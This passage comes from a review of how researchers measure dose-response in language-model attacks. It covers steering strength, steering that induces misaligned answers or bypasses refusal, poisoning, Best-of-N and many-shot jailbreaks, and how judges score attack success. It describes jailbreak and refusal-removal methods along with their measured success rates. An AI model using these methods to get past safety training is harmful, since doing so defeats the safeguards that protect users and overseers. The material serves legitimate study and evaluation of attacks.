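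For the cost, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, it increases by about

½ × V × α²

where V is the average variance of M(z) over the words that could come next. The square has the same origin as in the theory of poisoning: a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum of its error. Doubling a small strength quadruples the cost, while the gain in the target concept at most roughly doubles if the concept's probability is already near the middle of its curve. Close to zero, the gain is roughly proportional to strength, so weak steering gives the most effect per unit of cost.

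The quadratic rule holds only when the steering vector is small. Layers in real models rescale their input to a standard size, so a very large steering vector makes up nearly all of that input. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the loss in performance levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models. The loss in performance followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength in all of them. Another model judged the presence of a concept in 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and this mostly followed an S-curve. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the output degenerated. The researchers recommend finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect within a chosen limit on performance loss.

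### Measuring steerability by a slope

Tan and colleagues summarize a curve by its slope. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the answer showing the trait against the other answer, which equals the difference between the model's scores for the two. They averaged these log-odds at each of seven steering strengths (multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5), fitted a straight line to the averages and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the answer showing the trait by about 2.7. Unlike an EC50, the slope can be estimated without knowing the ceiling. But it depends on the unit of strength, and if the curve bends, it also depends on the range of strengths tested.

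"Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors" tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, so steerability seemed to depend more on the behavior than on the model. Within a dataset, the slope of the dose-response curve varied greatly from question to question. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that steering toward the trait made the model less likely to show it.

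Negative slopes are a problem for the idea that each prompt has its own tolerance, because a prompt with a negative slope has no positive strength at which it begins to respond. An average slope near zero could also result from two groups of prompts that move in opposite directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of prompts that move the wrong way alongside the slope. Part of the variation comes from the test format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the desired answer was labeled with a particular letter, even though the letters had been balanced when the vector was made.

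Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, looked at model size. They steered versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward and away from refusal, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the expected answer. The effect became smaller as the models became larger. With x as the number of parameters in billions, they fitted

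peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three sizes are too few to establish an exponential law, because a formula with three adjustable constants can fit three such points almost regardless of the true relationship.

Ali and colleagues added or subtracted each vector at a single strength, so their results can't show whether the larger models differed in potency or in efficacy. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that activations grow with model size, so a fixed raw strength is a smaller relative dose in a larger model. This may explain only part of the result, since Ali and colleagues took each model's vectors from its own activations, which would tend to make the larger models' vectors larger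 too. They suggest scaling up the vector next.

They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at every model size. Their explanation is that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for an increase.

### When the output stops making sense

Nadaf tested a wide enough range of strengths to show what happens when steering goes too far. He added the "reckless writer" direction to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on harmful data, at three layers and every token position. At each strength, a judge model scored 700 answers to general questions for alignment and coherence, both from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. For comparison, Nadaf added a random vector of the same norm. Strength is a fraction of the median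 norm, and the other figures are percentages.

| Strength | Misaligned, reckless direction | Coherent, reckless direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 5.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 19.8 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 45.4 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 86.9 |
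| 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As steering strength increases to 0.30, misalignment rises steeply while nearly every answer remains coherent. At 0.30, the model gave more misaligned answers than a version fine-tuned on harmful advice, whose answers were misaligned 27.7 percent of the time. The random vector pushed the activations equally far without this effect, so distance alone is not enough. But Nadaf tried only one random direction, and another might have behaved differently.

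At 0.50, the misalignment rate drops to 5.4 percent, but the model has not become safer. Only about one answer in 20 is still coherent, and 87 percent of those are misaligned. The measured rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

share misaligned ≈ share coherent × share misaligned among coherent answers

The first factor falls sharply between strengths of 0.30 and 0.50, while the second continues to rise, from about 46 to 87 percent. The 87 percent figure also needs caution, because it is based on about 30 of 700 answers, and the prompts that still get a coherent answer at that strength may not be typical.

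The response rises and then falls, so an S-curve is the wrong shape to fit to the whole table. The fitted midpoint would not be the EC50 for misalignment, because the later zeros may lower the fitted ceiling, or the program may fit a falling curve whose midpoint describes the loss of coherence.

Leaving out the high strengths makes the fit legitimate, but the ceiling remains unknown because misalignment is still rising at 0.30, and each step up to that point adds more than the one before. The halfway point would be at a strength of about 0.26 if the ceiling is 50 percent, and just above 0.30 if it is 100 percent. Nadaf had decided in advance to analyze only strengths up to 0.30 and fitted a straight line with a slope of 2.21 (95 percent interval 0.50 to 3.98), an average rise of 22 percentage points for each additional 0.1 of strength. The line shows that misalignment increases with dose,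 but it describes the curve poorly, since it implies a rate of about minus 8 percent at 0.10.

Averages are also hard to interpret near the point of collapse. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines a threshold as the steering strength at which a model's first attempts average 30 out of 100 for quality. At that strength, most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so few resembled the average. The threshold also varied so much between features that the researchers had to estimate it separately for each one.

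Nadaf's random vector had the same norm as the reckless vector but disturbed the model far less. At 0.50, 86.9 percent of answers remained coherent with the random vector, compared with 4.7 percent with the reckless one. A control can also be matched by how much it disturbs the model rather than by norm. Raj used vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount as the steering vectors, along with random directions of equal norm and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real steering vectors had a substantially larger effect on the target behavior than any of these controls.

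### From chat to agents

A steering strength chosen in ordinary chat may have a different effect when the same model works as an agent. Pinto compared the two settings in eight cases, steering models either to induce a trait or to bypass refusal. The table gives the EC50 in each setting for the six cases that passed his checks. The last column shows how much the ratio of the two effects at the same strength varied. Pinto completed that analysis before he added Gemma.

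| Model and aim | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent EC50 ÷ chat EC50 | Agent effect ÷ chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
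| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | not calculated |

Llama needed a higher steering dose when acting as an agent, while OLMo, Gemma and the larger Qwen model needed a lower one. The smaller Qwen model showed no clear difference.

In each of the five cases with a ratio of effects, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. A difference in EC50 can explain much of this. If the agent responds at lower doses than the chat model, the ratio of the agent's effect to the chat model's is large at doses where the agent has already changed and the chat model has barely started to. At high doses both are near their maximum, and the ratio approaches 1 or falls slightly below it. Llama follows the reverse pattern. At certain strengths the two patterns give nearly the same ratio. It was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at 53, although their EC50s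 had moved in opposite directions.

The evidence that EC50 shifts in opposite directions across models is lopsided, because only Llama's rose. It rose by 1.01 when Pinto used all steering strengths, with a 95 percent interval of 0.78 to 1.27. When he excluded strengths above his limit for reliable readings, the interval was −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. His checks also made upward shifts harder to detect than downward ones, so the table doesn't show how common upward shifts are.

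One of those checks compares the results with those from random vectors of equal size. A case passes only if both EC50s are below the strength at which the difference between chat and agent is no longer larger than the difference under random vectors. Two cases failed, Starling-7B and the OLMo-2-7B case whose fitted curve had its midpoint past the strength at which the output collapsed. In the OLMo case, only 23 percent of the agent's outputs were coherent at a strength of 30, and 1 percent at 43. The fitted EC50s implied an upward shift of 20.4, but the points where the measured responses first crossed one half implied a downward shift of 3.6. Pinto treats neither as correct. Across 56 ways of analyzing the data, only a quarter agreed on the direction of the shift, compared with at least 93 percent in every case that passed.

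Pinto looked for a way to predict the shifts without running the full experiment. One of his measures had ranked the first four models perfectly, and then the first five. Before testing Gemma, he predicted that its EC50 would rise, and by more than any other model's relative to activation size. The fitted formula forecast an increase of 56, but the EC50 fell by 886. He had also expected to find cases where the EC50 could be calculated but the ratio of effects could not, and found none. He attributed the earlier failures to calculate a ratio to the choice of steering strengths rather than to the models.

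Activation size doesn't explain the shifts either. Activations were 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting in all five comparisons, so the same vector was a relatively larger dose. That should have lowered every EC50, including Llama's. For now, measuring the dose-response curve in the agent itself seems to be the only reliable way to choose a steering strength for it.

### What the same effect costs

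When two steered models differ in potency, comparing their side effects at the same strength is misleading, because one is receiving a larger effective dose. Bhandari and Wade compared them at the same behavioral effect. They wanted to know whether steering does more harm in quantized models, whose parameters are stored with fewer bits to save memory. For each version of a model, they measured the behavior at a range of strengths and found the strength α* at which it had moved a fixed fraction of the way from its baseline to its extreme. The fraction was usually one half, and 0.4 or 0.3 if steering at one half cost the unquantized model too much. They then calculated

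cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

Accuracy here is the share of correct answers to 200 math word problems from the GSM8K test. The target effect comes from the unquantized model, but the steering strength needed to reach it is specific to each version.

Steering toward a positive or negative tone caused a loss of 2 to 5 percentage points in the three unquantized models. With 8-bit parameters, the loss was 1.0 point smaller on average, and the 90 percent interval, from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger, was within the 3-point margin the researchers had set for treating two losses as equivalent. With 4-bit parameters, the loss was 1.7 points smaller on average, but the interval, from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger, was too wide to support a conclusion.

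Comparing how much accuracy models lose at the same steering effect can hide differences that existed before steering. Storing each of Mistral-7B's weights in 4 bits reduced its accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 percent before any steering. Steering then seemed to reduce accuracy less than in the unquantized model, partly because there was less accuracy left to lose.

The method failed when Bhandari and Wade steered the length of answers. Steering toward longer answers lengthened them gradually until the text ran on without ending. Steering toward shorter ones reduced the length by 12 to 30 percent, depending on the model, before the output abruptly became empty. The program recorded a length of zero when every answer failed, and it often used that zero as the extreme of the behavior. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 203 tokens without steering and 258 at a strength of 40, so the halfway point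 should be about 230. Using zero as the extreme moves it to about 101, which is below the baseline even though the steering was meant to lengthen the answers.

In all 60 runs, the supposed half-effect point was on the edge of the collapse. The estimated loss of accuracy averaged 53 percentage points where at least 30 percent of the nearby outputs had failed, and 8 points where fewer than 5 percent had. Bhandari and Wade corrected the method by first excluding every strength at which more than 10 percent of answers failed, and then looking for the extreme. With this correction, a moderate increase in length lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points in the unquantized Qwen model and 2.1 points in the unquantized Gemma model. These figures are approximate because the researchers had measured accuracy at strengths chosen under the original rule.

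Comparing methods at equal effect also avoids having to convert angles into added strengths. Nguyen and colleagues plotted steering success against performance on other tasks. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time but reduced performance by 10 to 20 percent. Rotating the activation preserved performance but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. At the same success rate as adding a vector, their own method, which is designed to reach a given similarity to the target direction with the least disruption, was up to 20 percent more accurate.

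Raj instead set a limit on lost accuracy and looked for the largest change in behavior within it. He tested seven behaviors in four models, allowing accuracy on three standard tests to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. After choosing each steering strength, he repeated the measurements on new questions. At the 1-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points and 76.8 percent at 5. Some settings that met the limit on the three tests still reduced performance on other tasks.

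## What should count as the response?

Two studies can use the same dose unit and still be incomparable because they have different endpoints. An endpoint is the behavior a researcher chooses to measure, together with the rule for scoring it. The same problem can arise within one study. Tan, Huang and Li used a poison to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to reply "Sure". The same dose looks very potent to someone who scores only the first word, but looks like a failure to someone who scores the whole answer for harm.

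### What the common endpoints miss

| Endpoint | How researchers score it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | How much less predictable the output becomes | Harmful text that is fluent and therefore predictable |
| Switch of language | Whether the reply is in the planted language | Whether the same dose could plant a harmful behavior |
| Refusal | Whether the reply contains a refusal phrase | Whether a reply without such a phrase answers the request |
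| Judged harmfulness | A rating by a person, a classifier or a model | Whatever the judge gets wrong |
| Probability of a fixed answer | The probability the model gives to one prepared text | Every other harmful answer the model might write |

The first two are easy to score accurately, but they are proxies for the behaviors people worry about. The last, which Anil and colleagues used for many-shot prompts, shows small changes long before the model writes anything harmful.

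Refusal and harmfulness are easy to confuse, since a model that stops refusing seems to have started complying. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each reply a risk score. The third scorer was a language model following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme, which combine three ratings:

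score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
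| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT instructions, while persuasion moves from seventh to first. The researchers read one model's final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The classifier rates translation much higher than the third scorer does and fictional scenes much lower, so the two differ in more than strictness.

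The same gap appears when an attacker edits a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, applied such an attack to a Qwen model. The attack's success rate was 88 percent when measured by a check for refusal phrases, but 12 percent when a language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

### What a success rate estimates

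Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when two attack success rates can be compared. They start with clinical trials. If 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the old one, the difference is a fact about those two groups. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients outside the trial, so it uses the observed rates as estimates of survival in that wider population.

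An attack success rate is also an estimate, but researchers often don't say what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues propose defining that quantity through a threat model with three parts: a criterion for what truly counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test requests come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Researchers also have to state how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

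A comparison then has to meet two conditions. First, the quantities must be meaningful to compare, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition, however many patients take part. Second, the success rates must be valid measurements of those quantities, so the test requests have to represent the intended goals and the judge has to apply the intended criterion.

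Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which varying the model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and optimizing a string of characters scored 0.31. The experimenters drew 392 answers per request for the first method and kept the most promising one, but drew only one answer per request for the second. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98 percent, so the two scores measure different things.

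Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the sampling experiment, drawing 49 answers per request at each setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance often produces a success in that many attempts. In the extreme case where every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-answer rate is still 0.2, but practically every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts.

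They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an earlier comparison of attacks, 50 times each at a high temperature and without any attack. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83 percent of them. In the earlier comparison, the best attack had reached 88 percent and most of the others were below 60, although the judges were not identical. The baseline on a dose-response curve should therefore get as many attempts as every other point, so an attack allowed 50 attempts should be compared with 50 attempts at the plain request.

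The test requests can raise the baseline too. The same 160 requests included questions about using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies, on any reasonable reading, don't forbid a model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation if answered.

Their framework covers attacks made through prompts. They say measurement theory is also useful for attacks that use a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, but they leave these out because those attacks need a different setup. For poisoning and fine-tuning, the threat model would presumably also have to include a distribution of training runs, since two runs at the same dose can have very different results.

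### How judge errors change the curve

Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 10 percent of 1,000 attempts. A judge that catches 90 percent of successes finds 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of failures, it adds 90 of the other 900. The reported rate is 18 percent, and half of the reported successes are false. In general,

reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where c is the share of real successes the judge catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags.

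If c and f are the same at every dose, the judge compresses the whole curve into the range between f and c. The invented fine-tuning curve used earlier had a baseline of 0.02, a ceiling of 0.92 and an EC50 of 100 examples. With this judge, the measured baseline would be about 0.12 and the ceiling about 0.84, but the halfway point would still be at 100 examples. This kind of error therefore leaves the EC50 unchanged but shifts a dose defined by a fixed success rate. The true curve reaches 20 percent at 50 examples, while the measured one reaches it at about 36.

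However, the error rates may well change with dose. Strong steering and heavy fine-tuning can produce garbled text, which some classifiers flag as harmful, and this shifts the measured EC50 too.

A judge's error rates can also differ between models, even when its overall accuracy is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. For the first model, it catches 90 percent of successes and mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes, so the measured rate is 60 percent. For the second, those figures are 76 and 16 percent, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The paper also cites published results in which a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent, reversing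 the order of the models.

A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores every model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counts a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agree. It argues that any bias in this panel doesn't change the gaps between models, because the same panel scores them all. But by the formula above, a bias common to all models still shrinks the gaps, and a bias that differs between models can reverse them. The study also checks how the models rank when the number of judges required to agree varies from one to five. This is better evidence, but it wouldn't reveal an error that all five judges share.

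Automated judges do sometimes share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, their accuracy was close to chance. People had labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that are easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are guessing in general. Flagged answers are still the right ones to examine when deciding how far to trust a reported success.

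The choice of judge model can outweigh the choice of attack. Davis and colleagues ran four prompt attacks against Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used three small language models as judges, all with the same instructions. One attack, which optimizes a string of characters, had a success rate of 6 percent with a Qwen judge and 88 percent with a Gemma judge. It was the most successful of the four under Gemma, but an attack that rewrites the prompt step by step was the most successful under the other two judges. The judge also guided the attacks while they ran, so part of the difference may come from the attacks rather than the scoring. The judge's instructions also matter. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), six scoring methods differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, even with the same judge model.

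Davis and colleagues propose having a model read only the answer and reconstruct the request that the answer would satisfy. The judge then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than similar decoys. For the attack above, this reduced the spread between judges from 82 percentage points to 12. The method almost never counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes, so it would tend to lower a curve's ceiling.

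### Repeated attempts

With a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a chance p and N attempts, the formula is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The number of attempts can itself be a dose. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent models the same harmful request with small random changes, such as altered capitalization, until one version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of 159 requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The rate rose to 41 percent with up to 100 altered versions per request, and to 78 percent with up to 10,000. The researchers read every output that the automatic judge flagged.

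If every request had a 0.6 percent chance at each attempt, about 45 percent would succeed within 100 attempts, which is close to the measured figure. But nearly all would succeed within 1,000, whereas 22 percent still held out after 10,000. The requests must differ widely in how hard they are. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

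When the success rate is high, the left side is approximately the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they tended to underestimate it for the most vulnerable models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law appears only in the average across requests. For any single request, the chance that the model resists all N attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law, and they confirmed it request by request in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests soon drop out and the very hard ones remain.

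A simple case shows how. If the chances p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still holding out is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

After 9 attempts, a tenth of the requests have not succeeded, and after 99 attempts, a hundredth have not. A request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2 percent chance of not succeeding within 9 attempts. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share that have not succeeded falls as N^(−b). When b is small, many requests are extremely hard, so the curve flattens. Llama 3 8B was the one model that did not follow the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve. As with Trevan's mice, the shape of the curve reflects how much the subjects differ.

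How far such a curve can be extrapolated depends on requests that have rarely or never succeeded. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which gives a power law for large N. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law and proposes a model in which the chances approximately follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests, so the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts. The model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted success rates at 10,000. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to few attempts will underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Hughes and colleagues saw errors in that direction. Biroli tested only models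 with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt rather than by changing its text.

The number of attempts also affects curves for other kinds of dose. Suppose the success rate of a single answer rises from 0 to 1 with the number of fine-tuning examples, with an EC50 of 100 and a Hill coefficient of 2. If every request has the same chance of success at a given dose, counting the best of 32 answers lowers the EC50 to about 15. If each request either always or never succeeds at a given dose, the EC50 stays at 100. Hu and colleagues' success rates of 50.9 percent for one attempt and 92.7 percent for 32 fall between these two cases.

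False successes accumulate over repeated attempts just as real ones do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of failures will produce a 39.5 percent success rate over 50 attempts per request, even if none succeeds. They also had Llama 2 7B answer each of their 50 requests 100 times without any attack. The share of requests counted as succeeding at least once was 100 percent with keyword matching, 80 percent with the classifier, 50 percent with the StrongREJECT instructions, and about 42 percent when one of the researchers read the answers informally. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N fell from the strongest attack to the weakest when the success rates were multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

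The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the scoring rule stays the same. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded for 64 percent of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while the attack with nested fictional scenes succeeded for 32 percent with only one. When both could draw at most five answers, the rewriting attack succeeded for 16 percent and the nested-scene attack for 66 percent. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. With 50 requests and no repeated runs, the researchers don't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant.

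### One attack, many settings

Most attacks require the experimenter to choose settings, and a published success rate often comes from the best choice. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a letter code through worked examples and then sends the request in that code. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, the average success rate across all settings was 15.9 percent, and every request succeeded under at least one setting. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three figures.

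The average depends on which settings the experimenters include, so it doesn't describe the attack alone. The 100 percent figure also comes from giving each request 36 chances. Without a comparison to 36 attempts at the best setting, it's unclear how much of that success comes from the variety of settings and how much from repetition. By the paper's definition, the best setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the code can't explain its success.

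The number of worked examples, which is the dose in many-shot prompting, had no consistent effect here, and more examples often lowered success. At the setting that left the letters unchanged, success rates for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 examples were 81, 80, 51, 70, 63 and 49 percent. At the three settings that changed the most letters, success rates were 17 to 28 percent with one example and zero with two or more. A study that fixed the other settings differently could therefore report a different curve for the same range of examples.

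### Changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can measure a response before the model writes anything. A small exploratory experiment did this with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent was bad. The experimenter compared each model's activations at one layer with those of a model trained only on good advice. The activations drifted 28 percent as far at a 5 percent dose as at the full dose, and 45 percent as far at a 10 percent dose.

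The behavior of the same models seemed to change only at much higher doses. With the original open-ended questions, language-model judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose. After an automated search for more revealing questions, they began to do so at 50 percent. The effect therefore seems to begin at 5, 50 or 100 percent, depending on how it is measured. The halfway point of the drift is probably a little above 10 percent, a dose at which the judges had found no change in behavior.

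The drift doesn't prove that the 5 percent model is misaligned. Any change in training data moves a model's activations somewhat, and distance measures the size of that movement, not its effect. Distance is also a graded measure, while an answer is flagged only if it crosses the judge's cut-off. Wang and colleagues' finding is more specific, because the feature already more active in their models at 5 percent was linked to toxic characters. Better questions halved the dose at which the Llama models' misbehavior became visible, so at least part of the delay came from the test.

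## Can different kinds of dose be put on one scale?

Relative potency is an exchange rate between doses. Researchers need a similar rate to say how many shots are equivalent to one unit of steering, or how many poisoned documents are equivalent to one harmful training example. Published work suggests four possible common scales: the change in the log-odds of a behavior, in one layer's computation, or in the model's output, and the resources an attacker needs.

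### Log-odds as a common currency

Shots and steering are the easiest pair to compare, because a researcher can apply both to the same trained model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the joint effect of the two. The derivation assumes that the model either answers as a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one, or doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the persona after a prompt equal the log-odds before it plus the strength of the evidence in the prompt.

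Each shot shows an answer that fits the persona. If every shot counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots N, as in Arora and colleagues' law. The many-shot power law suggests that later shots add less. If the nth shot adds A × n^(−α), the first N shots together add about

A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

which Bigelow and colleagues write as γN^(1−α).

For steering, they assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that its log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's components. Each unit of steering strength m then shifts the log-odds by the same amount, a, whatever the prompt contains. If b is the log-odds with neither intervention, the full formula is

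log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

As an invented example, let b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without intervention, the model answers as the persona about once in 400 times. The odds become even when the right-hand side is zero, which takes (6 − 2m)² shots.

| Steering strength m | Log-odds with no shots | Shots needed for even odds | Probability at 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | 64 | 2% |
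| 0 | −6 | 36 | 12% |
| 1 | −4 | 16 | 50% |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 98% |

The first unit of steering replaces 20 shots, the next replaces 12, and the third replaces the last 4. A unit of steering in the opposite direction, used as a defense, makes an attacker add 28 shots. Each of these units changes the log-odds by exactly 2, but there is no fixed number of shots per unit of steering.

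### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. They measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona at 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, for each of 29 steering strengths. For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants with a few neighboring strengths left out, then predicted the results at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The predicted and measured numbers of shots needed to make the odds even correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

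The formula also worked in other settings. The correlation was 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.96 for a task with three answers, in which the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

High correlations are fairly easy to get with such data, because many of the measured probabilities are close to 1 and any formula that puts the rise in roughly the right place will correlate well with them. Holding out a few neighboring strengths mainly tests whether the formula can interpolate. A stricter test of whether the effects of steering and shots simply add up would include an interaction term and check whether it improves the predictions.

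The formula holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, this range was −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much higher strengths, the model broke down and the probability approached 50 percent even after many shots. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

At high numbers of shots, the formula and the power law give very different predictions. In the invented case without steering, the formula puts the probability of the persona's answer at 50 percent at 36 shots, 99.8 percent at 144, and within about one in a million of certainty at 400. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no lower limit, matched to the formula at 36 shots, gives only 71 percent at 144 and 81 percent at 400. Bigelow and colleagues use a power law to describe how evidence accumulates but convert the total into a probability with a logistic curve,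 so the chance of the other answer shrinks much faster than any power law. They chose personas they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 shots, so their results don't show which curve would better predict long harmful answers.

If safety training lowers the starting point in this case from −6 to −12, doubling the distance to even odds, the number of shots needed rises fourfold, from 36 to 144. Under Arora and colleagues' law, the number of shots would only double.

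### An exchange rate for each behavior

The constants a and γ apply to one model, one behavior and one steering vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both steering and shots had less effect on narcissism than on the other personas. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compared steering with a writing task and found that even closely related endpoints can give different exchange rates.

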